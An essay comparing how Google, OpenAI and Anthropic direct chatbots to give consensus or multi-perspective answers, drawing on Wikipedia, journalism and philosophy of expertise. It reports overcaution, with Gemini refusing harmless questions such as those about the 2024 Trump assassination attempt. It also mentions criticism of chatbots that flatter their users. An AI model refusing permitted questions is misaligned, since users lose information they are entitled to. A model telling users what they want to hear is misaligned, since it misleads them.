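# Consensus Facts and Multiple Perspectives in Generative AI Answers

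## The policy and the ideas behind it

Companies that make AI chatbots publish rules for handling sensitive questions, such as those about politics, religion, medicine and disputed events. The wording varies, but the rules mostly call for one of two kinds of answer. A *consensus answer* states one position as established because the relevant experts and evidence support it. A *multi-perspective answer* describes several positions without endorsing one. The companies hope to spread less misinformation by giving consensus answers, and to avoid unfairly favouring one side of a dispute by giving multi-perspective answers.

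*Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google's page about its chatbot, includes sample prompts about a false claim and a question with no clear answer. In the first, the user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Google wants Gemini to explain warmly that the claim is not factual, give the facts, note that some people believe the claim, and set out a few of their popular arguments. In the second, the user asks which state is better, North Dakota or South Dakota. Google sees no clear answer, so Gemini should point out that people differ, offer a range of relevant and authoritative information, and perhaps ask the user a question in return.

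The two prompts get different treatment because evidence can settle only one of them. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last revised in July 2024, calls for multiple perspectives on "subjective" topics. Its example is anything that neither primary-source facts nor authoritative sources can verify, like an opinion on what is "best" or "worst". Rock samples and tracking records verify the moon landing, but no comparable evidence shows which Dakota is better.

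### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Google describes the training in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model processes text, much of it from public sources, and learns to predict the next word. For example, it learns that "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and". Developers usually let the model occasionally choose a somewhat less likely word, which makes the writing less dull but also means that the same question can get different answers. The model produces wording that fits the patterns in its training text rather than looking up stored facts, and a false statement may fit those patterns as well as a true one.

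In *post-training*, developers turn this predictor into something that answers questions usefully. They first train it further on selected examples of excellent answers, which experts write or review. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two or more answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher with the reward model. As a result, the LLM's answers become more like the ones the raters liked. If the raters tended to prefer confident answers to careful ones, or liked one party's arguments more, the LLM's answers will reflect that preference.

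Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, in which the software searches for documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Retrieval makes *grounding* possible, which means basing the statements in an answer on identified sources that support them. It brings in recent information that the training text lacked, but it also adds places where mistakes can occur. Google lists the search query, the model's interpretation of the results, and how the model uses them in the final text. Gemini drafts several answers in this way. A safety check then removes drafts that break the company's guidelines, and the software ranks the rest by quality and shows the best one.

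Falsehoods and one-sidedness can enter unintentionally at any of these stages. Popular misconceptions appear often in ordinary text. Google uses the term "data voids" for subjects with so little reliable text that the model has mostly poor material to learn from. If one side of a controversy writes more of the training data, the model can present that side's framing as neutral, and Google concedes that Gemini can absorb favourable or hostile views of particular politicians in the same way. Safety rules can have a similar effect. Gemini sometimes mistakes a harmless prompt for a forbidden one, and if it refuses a question about one side of an issue but answers the same question about the other, users will reasonably suspect bias.

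### What the companies ask of their models

Google's rules fill a few web pages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a much longer document, the Model Spec, with ranked instructions and dozens of sample answers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses *Claude's constitution* in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The PDF edition, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), dates from January and consists mostly of considerations for Claude to weigh, because Anthropic expects fixed rules to miss some situations. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

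OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) has a chapter on truth-seeking, with sections on objectivity and on having no agenda. An August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how the model should deal with false or unsupported premises, such as the one in the moon landing prompt. A larger rewrite on October 29, 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, so that models can exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remained one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 wording is still a reasonable guide to what OpenAI wants.

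Anthropic has also addressed politics separately, in a November 2025 post on what it calls "political even-handedness". Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI" at the time. The post quotes character traits, written in Claude's voice, that Anthropic has trained its models on since early 2024. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) followed in April, ahead of the US midterm elections.

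| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a stance | None unless the user asks for a specific view; a range of views if the user asks for an "opinion" | Objective by default; argues for any side on request | Avoids strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree |
| Proportion | A wide range of views, with no rule on how much space each gets | Attention in proportion to a view's acceptance and its evidence | Equal depth and engagement for competing political views |
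| Refusing | Should be rare and come with a reason | Avoiding a topic because it is sensitive counts as pushing an agenda | Willing to discuss politics; no propaganda or text for political ads |
| Settled facts | Factual answers with authoritative sources; no harmful medical claims against consensus | Emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support; no "false neutrality" | Answers on politics should be accurate as well as balanced |

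The companies agree on the default for taking a stance but differ over what can change it. OpenAI ranks its instructions by how easily others can override them. A hint is enough to change an answer's tone, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, so that a change of factual stance stays visible to the person who asked for it. A user whose messages sound conservative should therefore get the same account of immigration as one whose messages sound progressive. The October 2026 version keeps this rule. According to Newsroom America's summary, the model should not infer that a user wants a slanted answer merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

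Google wants Gemini to write one-sided text when a user explicitly asks for it, such as a letter on how lower taxes help communities. OpenAI even allows an argument that Stalin was a good leader, provided the answer mentions the millions of deaths. Anthropic's traits are more restrictive as written. Claude is not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda, so the purpose of a tax letter would matter.

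OpenAI's default also protects some users better than others. Businesses that build products on its models may instruct them to take a side. In one example from the 2025 edition, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such an instruction. It promises never to use system messages, which are hidden instructions that it can add to a conversation, to compromise objectivity on purpose in ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover every product that runs on the same model.

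Google, Anthropic and OpenAI differ more than they appear to on how much space each view should get. Google asks for a wide range of views but leaves their relative weight open. Anthropic promises equal depth, which suits a disagreement between two political parties, where neither has a claim to more space, but poorly suits a scientific dispute with one dissenter. OpenAI's rule suits that dispute better because it gives little attention to a view with little support. But OpenAI measures support by both acceptance and evidence, which can conflict. Astrology, for example, has many believers and almost no evidence. The 2025 edition does not specify whose acceptance counts, and counting the public's would considerably change an answer on astrology.

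OpenAI has the most developed position on refusals. It holds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. An answer breaks the rule if it apologises and changes the subject, or if it pleasantly describes the square's monuments without mentioning the killings of 1989. A compliant answer describes the protests and the massacre, and adds that China censors discussion of them. Google says it aims to refuse less over time and to explain the refusals that remain.

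All three companies also want plain answers where a plain answer exists, but two of Google's tests can conflict. One is whether sources can verify a claim. The other is whether a topic is "potentially divisive", in which case Google expects users to want several points of view. Many topics are both verifiable and divisive. For example, people disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, though large studies have found no link. Gemini should state what the studies found under the first test, but present several views under the second. For medicine, a clause in Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* resolves the conflict. Gemini should not produce false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances in the real world, and Google includes among these any medical claim that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus" or evidence-based treatment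 methods. Google has no equivalent clause for climate science or the history of genocides, where the two tests also conflict.

Google also does not name the bodies whose agreement makes a consensus "established". In its overview, the company openly describes Gemini as grounded in "Google's understanding of authoritative information", which leaves Google to decide whose agreement counts.

### Wikipedia and the newsroom

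Editors faced the same problem long before chatbots did, and two of their solutions have shaped the current policies. The one closer to those policies is Wikipedia's neutral point of view, which the volunteer-written encyclopedia adopted in 2001, its first year. It requires editors to represent all the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". "Proportionately" refers to the rule of *due weight*, which gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public or among Wikipedia's editors. Wikipedia's own example is its article on the Earth, which gives no space to modern believers in a flat Earth. Such beliefs can have their own articles, but editors must still make the mainstream position clear in them. Gemini's moon landing answer follows much the same pattern.

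OpenAI cites scientific objectivity, deliberative discourse and frameworks that minimise "editorial bias" as influences. It does not name Wikipedia, but its summary of the core idea, fair representation of significant viewpoints from reliable sources, is very close to Wikipedia's wording. On Wikipedia, however, people who disagree argue about an article in public, cite sources at each other and revise the text, often for years. A chatbot writes a new answer in seconds for one reader, and nobody from the other side of the dispute sees it. The companies have adopted Wikipedia's standard without its editing procedure, so they have to apply it through some combination of training, instructions and testing.

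The policy's other source is the norm of balance in journalism. As the political scientist Robert Entman described it in 1989, reporters present the views of legitimate spokespeople for the conflicting sides in a significant dispute and give each side roughly equal attention. Much of the norm's appeal is that a reporter on a deadline can follow it without knowing who is right. It works tolerably well for a dispute between two parties in a legislature, but its weakness became clear in coverage of climate change.

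In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading US newspapers, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35% covered both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was much closer to what climate scientists were concluding at the time. The reporters in the first group quoted real people accurately, but by giving both views similar space they gave readers a wrong picture of the state of the science.

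The same effect is a problem for anyone who tries to achieve neutrality by checking facts alone. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, observes that there are many ways to deceive using only true statements, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis as a way of steering users. Stray proposes a different standard, *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial topic, an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would call it fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. This replaces the editor's judgment with that of the people in the dispute, but someone must still decide first which topics are controversial. If a company applied the standard to the moon landing, people who think it was faked could withhold approval until their view got equal treatment, and the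 answer would come to resemble the climate coverage of the 1990s.

### Two opposite errors

*False balance*, the error that Boykoff and Boykoff measured, is presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. *False certainty* is presenting a position as settled when experts disagree or when the question depends on values. Wikipedia's policy has a warning against each. Editors should not state facts as opinions, or seriously contested claims as facts.

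OpenAI's sample answers include mistakes in both directions. When asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a model breaks the rule against false neutrality if it replies that the question is complex, with many differing perspectives, instead of answering yes. When asked whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, a model makes the opposite mistake if it calls adoption "the better choice" and lists the reasons. OpenAI objects that this moralising tone may alienate people with good reasons to go to a breeder, and it wants the model to give the merits and drawbacks of both options.

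A company could eliminate false balance by having its model always state the best-supported position, but the model would then also pick a side on open questions, such as those about dogs, tax rates and the Dakotas. It could eliminate false certainty by having the model always present several views, but the model would then treat the moon landing as a matter of opinion. Any workable policy lies between these, and its position depends on three quantities: *p*, the probability that a question is settled, as estimated by the model or the people who train it; *B*, the harm of hedging on a settled question; and *C*, the harm of sounding certain on an open one. A consensus answer has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and a multi-perspective answer has an expected harm of *p* × *B*. The consensus answer is therefore less harmful when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

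If the two errors are equally bad, the bar is 0.5. If a company considers false certainty four times as bad as needless hedging, perhaps because it fears being accused of political bias, the bar rises to 0.8. Its model will then also hedge on every question that has a 0.5 to 0.8 probability of being settled, even though more than half of those questions have a settled answer. Lowering the bar would reduce needless hedging but increase false certainty. The company can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling settled questions from open ones.

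The harms also differ by subject, which helps explain why Google treats medicine as a special case. Someone who reads that doctors disagree about an effective treatment may go without it. That makes *B* large, which is a reason to set a low bar. But a low bar also produces some overconfident answers in the parts of medicine where doctors really do disagree.

Due weight allows an answer between stating only the consensus view and treating every view equally. A model can state the leading view, report how widely experts hold it, and describe the dissent in a sentence. To do this well, it needs a rough estimate of how many experts hold each view. A wrong estimate leads to milder forms of the same two errors, giving too much room to a fringe view or too little to a serious minority.

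The companies' published examples do little to show where the bar is. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have overdetermined answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Google's two examples have the same problem. Historians do not dispute the moon landing, and there is no authority on which Dakota is better. Whether a higher minimum wage is a good idea is much harder to classify. Economists have studied its effect on employment for decades and still disagree about its size, and part of the public disagreement is about what employers owe low-paid workers, which can't be settled with employment figures.

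## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

A person who asks about the minimum wage is usually asking several questions at once. The first step in applying the companies' policies is to decide whether evidence could settle the whole question or each part of it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts questions into three kinds. The model should answer a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, with the position that has the strongest scientific support. It should discuss a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, casually. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But people disagree about which kind a question belongs to. Someone who believes the Earth is flat would call its shape controversial, and many philosophers think that at least some moral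 questions have correct answers. A company therefore needs a test for deciding which disagreements leave a question open.

### Three tests of controversy

Philosophers of education have argued about such a test for years, because teachers face the same choice. *Directive* teaching aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, while *nondirective* teaching deliberately avoids persuading them. These correspond fairly closely to consensus and multi-perspective answers.

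Under the *behavioural criterion*, a matter is controversial if people disagree about it. A pollster could apply this test without knowing anything about the subject. But as Petrovic points out in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* (2016), it would make the Holocaust controversial, because a small number of people deny that it happened. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters wouldn't solve the problem, since any number would be arbitrary and a popular falsehood would still qualify. A better reply, which Petrovic attributes to Paul Anders and Nicholas Shudak, treats disagreement as necessary but not sufficient. Teachers then need a second criterion to tell a real dispute from denial.

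The philosopher Michael Hand proposed an *epistemic criterion* in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), under which a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Hand applies this criterion to moral questions as well as scientific ones. For example, Hand argues that there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality, so teachers should not present it as controversial, however many people object to it.

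Hand gives two arguments for the criterion, and Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds fault with both. The first is that a teacher who stays neutral about a well-proven claim teaches students that evidence never obliges them to believe anything. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), reply that students don't draw that lesson. When a teacher sets a maths problem and withholds the answer, students conclude that they are supposed to work it out. This reply is less convincing for chatbots, because someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism and gets a list of views is unlikely to think they are being asked to work out the answer themselves. Hand's second argument is that nobody can persuade students of an unproven claim by rational means alone, so a teacher who succeeds has indoctrinated them. Tillson objects that evidence can make a belief reasonable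 without making its denial unreasonable, and that a teacher can present such evidence honestly.

Tillson still defends the criterion for "momentous" propositions, where a mistaken belief does serious harm, such as the proposition that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. Tillson imagines a smoker with lung cancer who complains that nobody told him about the risk, and a doctor who answers, "you never asked". The doctor was wrong to keep quiet, and a chatbot that hedges on such a question does a similar kind of harm.

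The most serious objection to the epistemic criterion concerns who decides what reason allows. Petrovic describes Brett Bertucio's argument that power shapes the standard of reasonableness, and that the criterion therefore ends up mirroring the behavioural one. Hand has dismissed such arguments as relativism, and Petrovic replies that Hand must then explain where the standards come from. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) surveys the objections since 2008 and tries to rebut one objection, which Hand calls the "value worry". Tillson's practical solution is to require expert consensus before teaching directively, since most teachers know the evidence only through other people's testimony. A chatbot's information is also second-hand. Requiring consensus makes the criterion easier to apply, but people can still dispute who counts as an expert.

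The *political criterion* instead treats a matter as controversial when the shared public values of a liberal democracy entail no answer. Equal citizenship rules out slavery, for example, but does not fix the top rate of income tax. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that a related view, public reason liberalism, either has absurd consequences or must undermine itself to avoid them. This view would limit directive teaching to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. If some otherwise reasonable citizens reject evolution, schools must either stop teaching it as true or call those citizens unreasonable for rejecting the evidence, which brings back the epistemic criterion. Defenders can reply that public values should settle only moral and political matters and leave evolution to biologists. Petrovic, who had earlier defended the political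 criterion, moved to a hybrid approach in 2013. The criterion is harder to apply to chatbots than to schools, because chatbots serve people in many countries, including some that are not liberal democracies.

The companies don't name these criteria, but their policies resemble them. Of Google's two tests, divisiveness is close to the behavioural criterion and verifiability to the epistemic one. OpenAI's policy is closest to Hand where it calls for a plain answer if there is no "valid opposing perspective". Anthropic's reference to issues on which reasonable people disagree is also epistemic. But under its constitution, Claude should represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus it means. If it means the public's, this criterion is behavioural. Stray's maximum equal approval is mostly behavioural too, since it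 depends on what the existing sides think of the answer.

Mixing criteria may be reasonable. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate rests on false assumptions and that no single criterion suits every context. A company that mixes criteria should still decide which one prevails when they conflict, or it will leave that choice to the model in each case.

### The minimum wage question in parts

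When a user asks, "Does raising the minimum wage eliminate jobs, and should it be raised?" the answer needs to treat four kinds of material differently.

| Part | Example | What could settle it | Answer it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does "cost jobs" refer to people in work or to hours worked? | A choice of meaning | State the meaning, or answer for each one |
| Empirical claim | Did past increases reduce employment? | Comparisons with similar places that had no increase | A consensus answer where experts agree; otherwise the range of findings and the reasons they differ |
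| Prediction | Would an increase to $12 next year cost jobs in this city? | The outcome, once it is known | A forecast with its assumptions and uncertainty |
| Value judgement | Are higher wages for many people worth some lost jobs? | Evidence alone cannot settle it | A multi-perspective answer |

The definitions come first because they can change the factual answer. If a restaurant keeps all ten of its workers but cuts their weeks from 40 hours to 36, it has reduced working hours by a tenth without cutting any jobs. The word "cost" also implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurant jobs before an increase and 1,010 a year later, but would have had 1,030 without it. The increase has then reduced employment by 20 jobs, even though the number of jobs has grown.

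Parts of the empirical question are easy. A minimum wage below what every worker already earns changes little, and one of $500 an hour would eliminate most jobs. Economists disagree about increases of the size that governments consider, and the answer should explain why their estimates differ. One reason is that they choose different places for comparison, and another is that either result is possible in theory. Where many employers compete for workers, a higher minimum tends to reduce hiring. Where one employer dominates, it can have held wages down, and a moderate increase may then not reduce employment. This part of the answer contains several views, but because they are about evidence, the model can report which has more support.

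A prediction needs further assumptions, for example about how much local employers pay now and whether they can raise prices. Even an economist who is confident about the effects of past increases may be unsure about this one.

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about the second half of the question. Suppose that 100,000 people work 2,000 hours a year at $10 an hour, and that an increase to $12 would put 2,000 of them out of work. The 98,000 who keep their jobs gain $4,000 each, or $392 million in total. The other 2,000 lose $20,000 each, or $40 million. One person may support the increase because low-paid workers as a group gain $352 million. Another may oppose it because losing a job hurts a family far more than a raise helps one. A third may think the government should not set wages at all. An answer that reported the figures and concluded "so it should be raised" would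 rely on the first person's values without saying so.

OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy gives arguments for and against, then names fairness and efficiency as values to balance. It is a useful model for identifying the values in a dispute but a weaker one for handling the facts. It attributes to "opponents" the claim that higher taxes could discourage investment, although economists can study whether they do. From a minimum wage answer written this way, the user would learn that opponents expect job losses but not whether the evidence supports them.

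### Disagreement over claims and over values

Researchers in language technology have used the word "perspective" for everything from a political ideology to a single assertion. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, reviewed 227 papers and tried to put these concepts in order. They rated each concept from 1 to 5 on four properties, such as how much of a text it typically covers, and grouped concepts with similar ratings. The resulting scale runs from values and ideology at the general end, through stances, such as being for or against a policy, to arguments, opinions and claims at the specific end. The three researchers were the only raters, and they agreed only weakly on two of the four properties, so the exact order of the middle concepts is uncertain, though the distance between values and claims is much clearer.

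Daffara and colleagues conclude that diversity of values and diversity of factual claims need different standards. An answer can include a wide range of values because no evidence shows that one person should care more about liberty than equality. Factual claims must also meet standards of accuracy and logic. A model can therefore represent a side fairly without repeating everything that side asserts. If some opponents of a higher minimum wage believe that every increase has caused mass unemployment, the model can correct that claim and still give full weight to their objection to state control of wages.

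Stances are harder to interpret, because the same stance can come from a belief about facts or from a value. A poll may find that half the public opposes a minimum wage increase without showing whether they fear job losses or dislike regulation. One way to find out is to ask whether they would change their minds if the job forecast changed. Those who would disagree at least partly about facts, and better evidence might help them. For the rest, more studies would not address their objection.

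### Questions that resist sorting

Some questions contain assumptions. A user who asks "Why do governments keep raising the minimum wage when it always destroys jobs?" has assumed an empirical claim, and a model that only lists governments' motives has accepted it. The model should address the claim first. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an August 2026 test in which chatbots correctly debunked false narratives from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time on average. Mike Caulfield, an expert on information literacy, said a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". The comparison is sensible, but about one false narrative in four still went without a proper correction. A question can also assume a value judgment, as in "Why do greedy employers oppose a fair wage?" Here the model has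 no fact to correct, but it can explain employers' reasons without calling the employers greedy or the wage fair.

The answers to other questions depend on how a disputed word is defined. In June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked Gemini two questions of the same form: whether a biological man's saying he is a woman makes it so, and whether Israel's saying Jerusalem is its capital makes it so. On the first, Gemini distinguished biological sex from gender identity and answered yes for gender identity. On the second, it discussed Israel's position, recognition by other countries and international consensus. The group objected that Gemini had treated a mere declaration as sufficient in the first case. Two answers are thin evidence, but they show why questions of the same form can differ in substance. "Woman" and "capital" each have more than one meaning,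 and a declaration can accomplish more under some meanings than others. The model should give the answer under each main meaning and tell the user that people disagree about which meaning should apply.

Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. Daffara and colleagues give "pro-life" as an example of a one-sided term, and "illegal aliens" as one linked to conservative discourse. Sometimes each side has its own term and no neutral one exists. The model can then use a longer description, or attribute each term to the people who use it.

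Some facts come up mainly on one side of a debate. Supporters of a higher minimum wage cite the number of workers who would get a raise, and opponents cite cuts in hours. Both figures may be accurate, and they are still factual claims when campaigners use them. The model should check them as it would any other claim and include them if they affect the answer. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. Refusing to answer breaks OpenAI's rules. A compliant answer gives the averages from the official report and notes that factors such as income and access to good schools contribute to the differences. That context is also factual, so it needs the same checking as the scores.

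An answer to an empirical question can become a sign of party membership, as with the human contribution to climate change. The philosopher Emily Robertson, in a chapter summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes between experts and the public from disputes solely among experts. In the first kind, emotions and public interests are at stake, but the experts are not divided. A behavioural criterion would treat such a question as open, so a party could reopen any settled question by taking a position on it. The model should state the consensus and, where it is relevant, mention the political split as a separate fact. Few members of the public have a view on how to date a particular fossil, but if specialists are divided, the model should present more than one position.

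### The exception for basic rights

OpenAI makes an exception to its rule of neutrality on moral questions. When a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that genocide and slavery are wrong. The exception seems inconsistent with a policy that divides questions into facts and values, since no experiment shows that slavery is wrong.

The behavioural criterion justifies the exception poorly. Hardly anyone defends slavery openly today, but many Americans did in 1850, and a chatbot that followed the criterion then would have given both sides. The political criterion gives a better reason, because slavery contradicts the equal standing of persons on which liberal democracies rest. International law provides further support. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 prohibits slavery, and a convention of the same year makes genocide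 a crime. The epistemic criterion justifies the exception most directly. If every serious argument for slavery fails, people cannot reasonably disagree about it, even though the question is moral. A company that accepts this reason has to accept that argument can settle some questions of value.

OpenAI has been reluctant to go far in this direction. In explaining why its models follow a chain of command, it wrote that letting them choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's view of what is good for society, would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Saying that slavery is wrong is a much narrower judgement, but it is still a moral judgement by the company. Anthropic wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, like unresolved questions in physics, and to hold uncertain views where the case is uncertain. This doesn't require doubting every moral claim,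 just as open questions in physics don't make physicists doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun.

The harder problem is where the exception ends. "Fundamental human rights" cannot mean every right in the 1948 declaration, because Article 23 includes a right to "just and favourable remuneration", which might require a model to endorse a higher minimum wage. It also cannot cover every dispute in which someone invokes a right. In the abortion debate, one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a right to control one's own body. Euthanasia, OpenAI's own example of a question that calls for neutrality, involves a similar conflict. The exception works best where one party's basic rights are at stake and nobody has a comparable right on the other side, as is clearly the case with slavery.

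"Is genocide wrong?" has a plain answer, but whether a particular campaign of killing was a genocide depends on facts and on a legal definition that requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The model should answer that second question from the evidence and the findings of courts and historians, and should report real disagreement among them. If it skipped this step because genocide is always wrong, users could get it to condemn a campaign just by calling it a genocide.

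Some disputed moral questions, such as Hand's example of homosexuality, fall between slavery and euthanasia. Petrovic considers homosexuality settled under both the epistemic and the political criteria, but large parts of the world disagree. OpenAI's two examples of rights violations do not show what a model should do in such cases. OpenAI has a second rule, for questions with no moral ambiguity, but its examples are easy as well. In one, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the model should answer yes.

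### Finding misclassified questions

Misclassification often starts when software reacts to the topic of a question rather than its content. According to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*, Gemini declined to answer questions about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, replying that it could not help with "elections and political figures". The shooting was a public event with witnesses and video, but the question named a candidate. Quartz reported that when Gizmodo put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots earlier that year, Gemini refused half of them. Both cases are old by chatbot standards, but the same error can recur in a milder form if a model stops refusing and instead lists viewpoints on something that plainly happened.

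To find errors in how a model separates fact from value, a reviewer should split the question into parts and label each one as fact or value before reading the model's answer, since a fluent answer can make its own classification seem natural. Two reviewers with different politics should do this separately. If they label a part differently, it may be a borderline case, and the company needs to decide openly how to classify it.

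The reviewer can then ask of each sentence in the answer what finding would show it to be false. If no finding could, the sentence probably expresses a value, and the model should attribute it to someone or remove it. Words such as "better" and "fair" deserve particular attention. The model can also make the opposite error and present a claim that researchers have settled as an opinion, often with a phrase like "supporters say".

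A reviewer can also change the question, by replacing Trump with a politician from another party or period, or by asking about the minimum wage once with a hostile premise and once with a friendly one. The facts in the answer should stay the same. Because answers vary between attempts, the reviewer should ask each version several times before concluding that the wording made the difference.

Tests should also count settled questions treated as open separately from open questions treated as settled. If 80 of 100 test questions are open and 20 are settled, a model that always gives several views will classify 80% of the questions correctly but get every settled question wrong.

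## Deciding whether experts agree

A reviewer must know which questions are settled before counting those that a model presents as open. For empirical questions, this usually means looking for *expert consensus*, broad agreement among people with relevant expertise rather than majority opinion among the public. A chatbot's information is second-hand, so it has to assess experts from the outside, and philosophers have studied when an outsider can reasonably do this.

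### Why agreement is evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and track records. Arguments are of limited help, because a novice can't check most of the premises and a smooth debater may just be well rehearsed. Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Track records may be the best evidence, since anyone can check, for example, whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it.

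Counting experts is the most tempting method for a chatbot, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it works. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so someone who began at 50% should move to 80%. If *H* is the claim, and *X* and *Y* are endorsements by two experts, the weight of both together is

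(P(*X* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* | not *H*)) × (P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) ÷ P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)).

The first ratio is 4, which gives a probability of 80%. If the second expert investigates separately and is equally reliable, the second ratio is also 4, and the product of 16 raises the probability to 94%. If the second expert always repeats the first, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%, however many such experts are added. The second ratio is also 1 if the second expert agrees with the first 60% of the time whether the claim is true or false. If the second expert partly checks the first one's work, the ratio falls between 1 and 4. For example, if the second expert agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 86%.

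Goldman's example of agreement that adds no evidence is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this example does not always hold. For instance, if a hospital's doctors all defer to one surgeon because that surgeon's patients recover, their deference is some evidence that the surgeon is right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether outsiders' methods of judging experts reliably lead to better-justified beliefs. Even so, a thousand web pages that copy one press release should not be counted as separate opinions.

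LLMs learn from how often things appear in text. In *Consensus machines* (The Climate Brink, 2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calls LLMs "consensus machines" but adds that their consensus is the answer training makes most likely, not a vote of experts. He finds that this usually leads to mainstream answers on climate, vaccines and evolution, where the expert literature is large and consistent. There is less reason to expect it to work on a new question, or on one where a few sources supply most of the text.

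Goldman also distinguishes the primary questions in a field, such as what causes a disease, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and how prominent researchers assess it. A model that can't answer a primary question may still be able to answer the secondary questions well, and the companies' policies mostly require answers to secondary questions.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

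Experts who think independently can still agree for bad reasons. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, names luck, a shared bias and a deliberate decision to present a united front. Miller argues that agreement is good evidence when shared knowledge explains it better than any of these. This is likely when the experts use the same standards and concepts, several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. All three conditions are matters of degree. Miller does not require unanimity, and counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus even though a few scientists reject it.

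Psychiatry shows why common standards matter. In the 1960s, psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia much more often than those in London. When the US–UK Diagnostic Project assessed patients in both cities by the same criteria, most of the difference disappeared. Before that, doctors in the two cities could have agreed on how to treat schizophrenia while treating people with different illnesses.

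The evidence that HIV causes AIDS easily meets the condition on evidence. Researchers found the virus in patients, people who received infected blood developed AIDS, and drugs that block the virus keep patients alive. An error in one of these findings would not undermine the others. The old belief that bacteria can't live in the stomach had much weaker support. It relied heavily on the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer, who reported in 1954 that he had found none in biopsies from more than 1,000 people. Palmer had used a stain that shows stomach bacteria poorly, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later traced most stomach ulcers to a bacterium.

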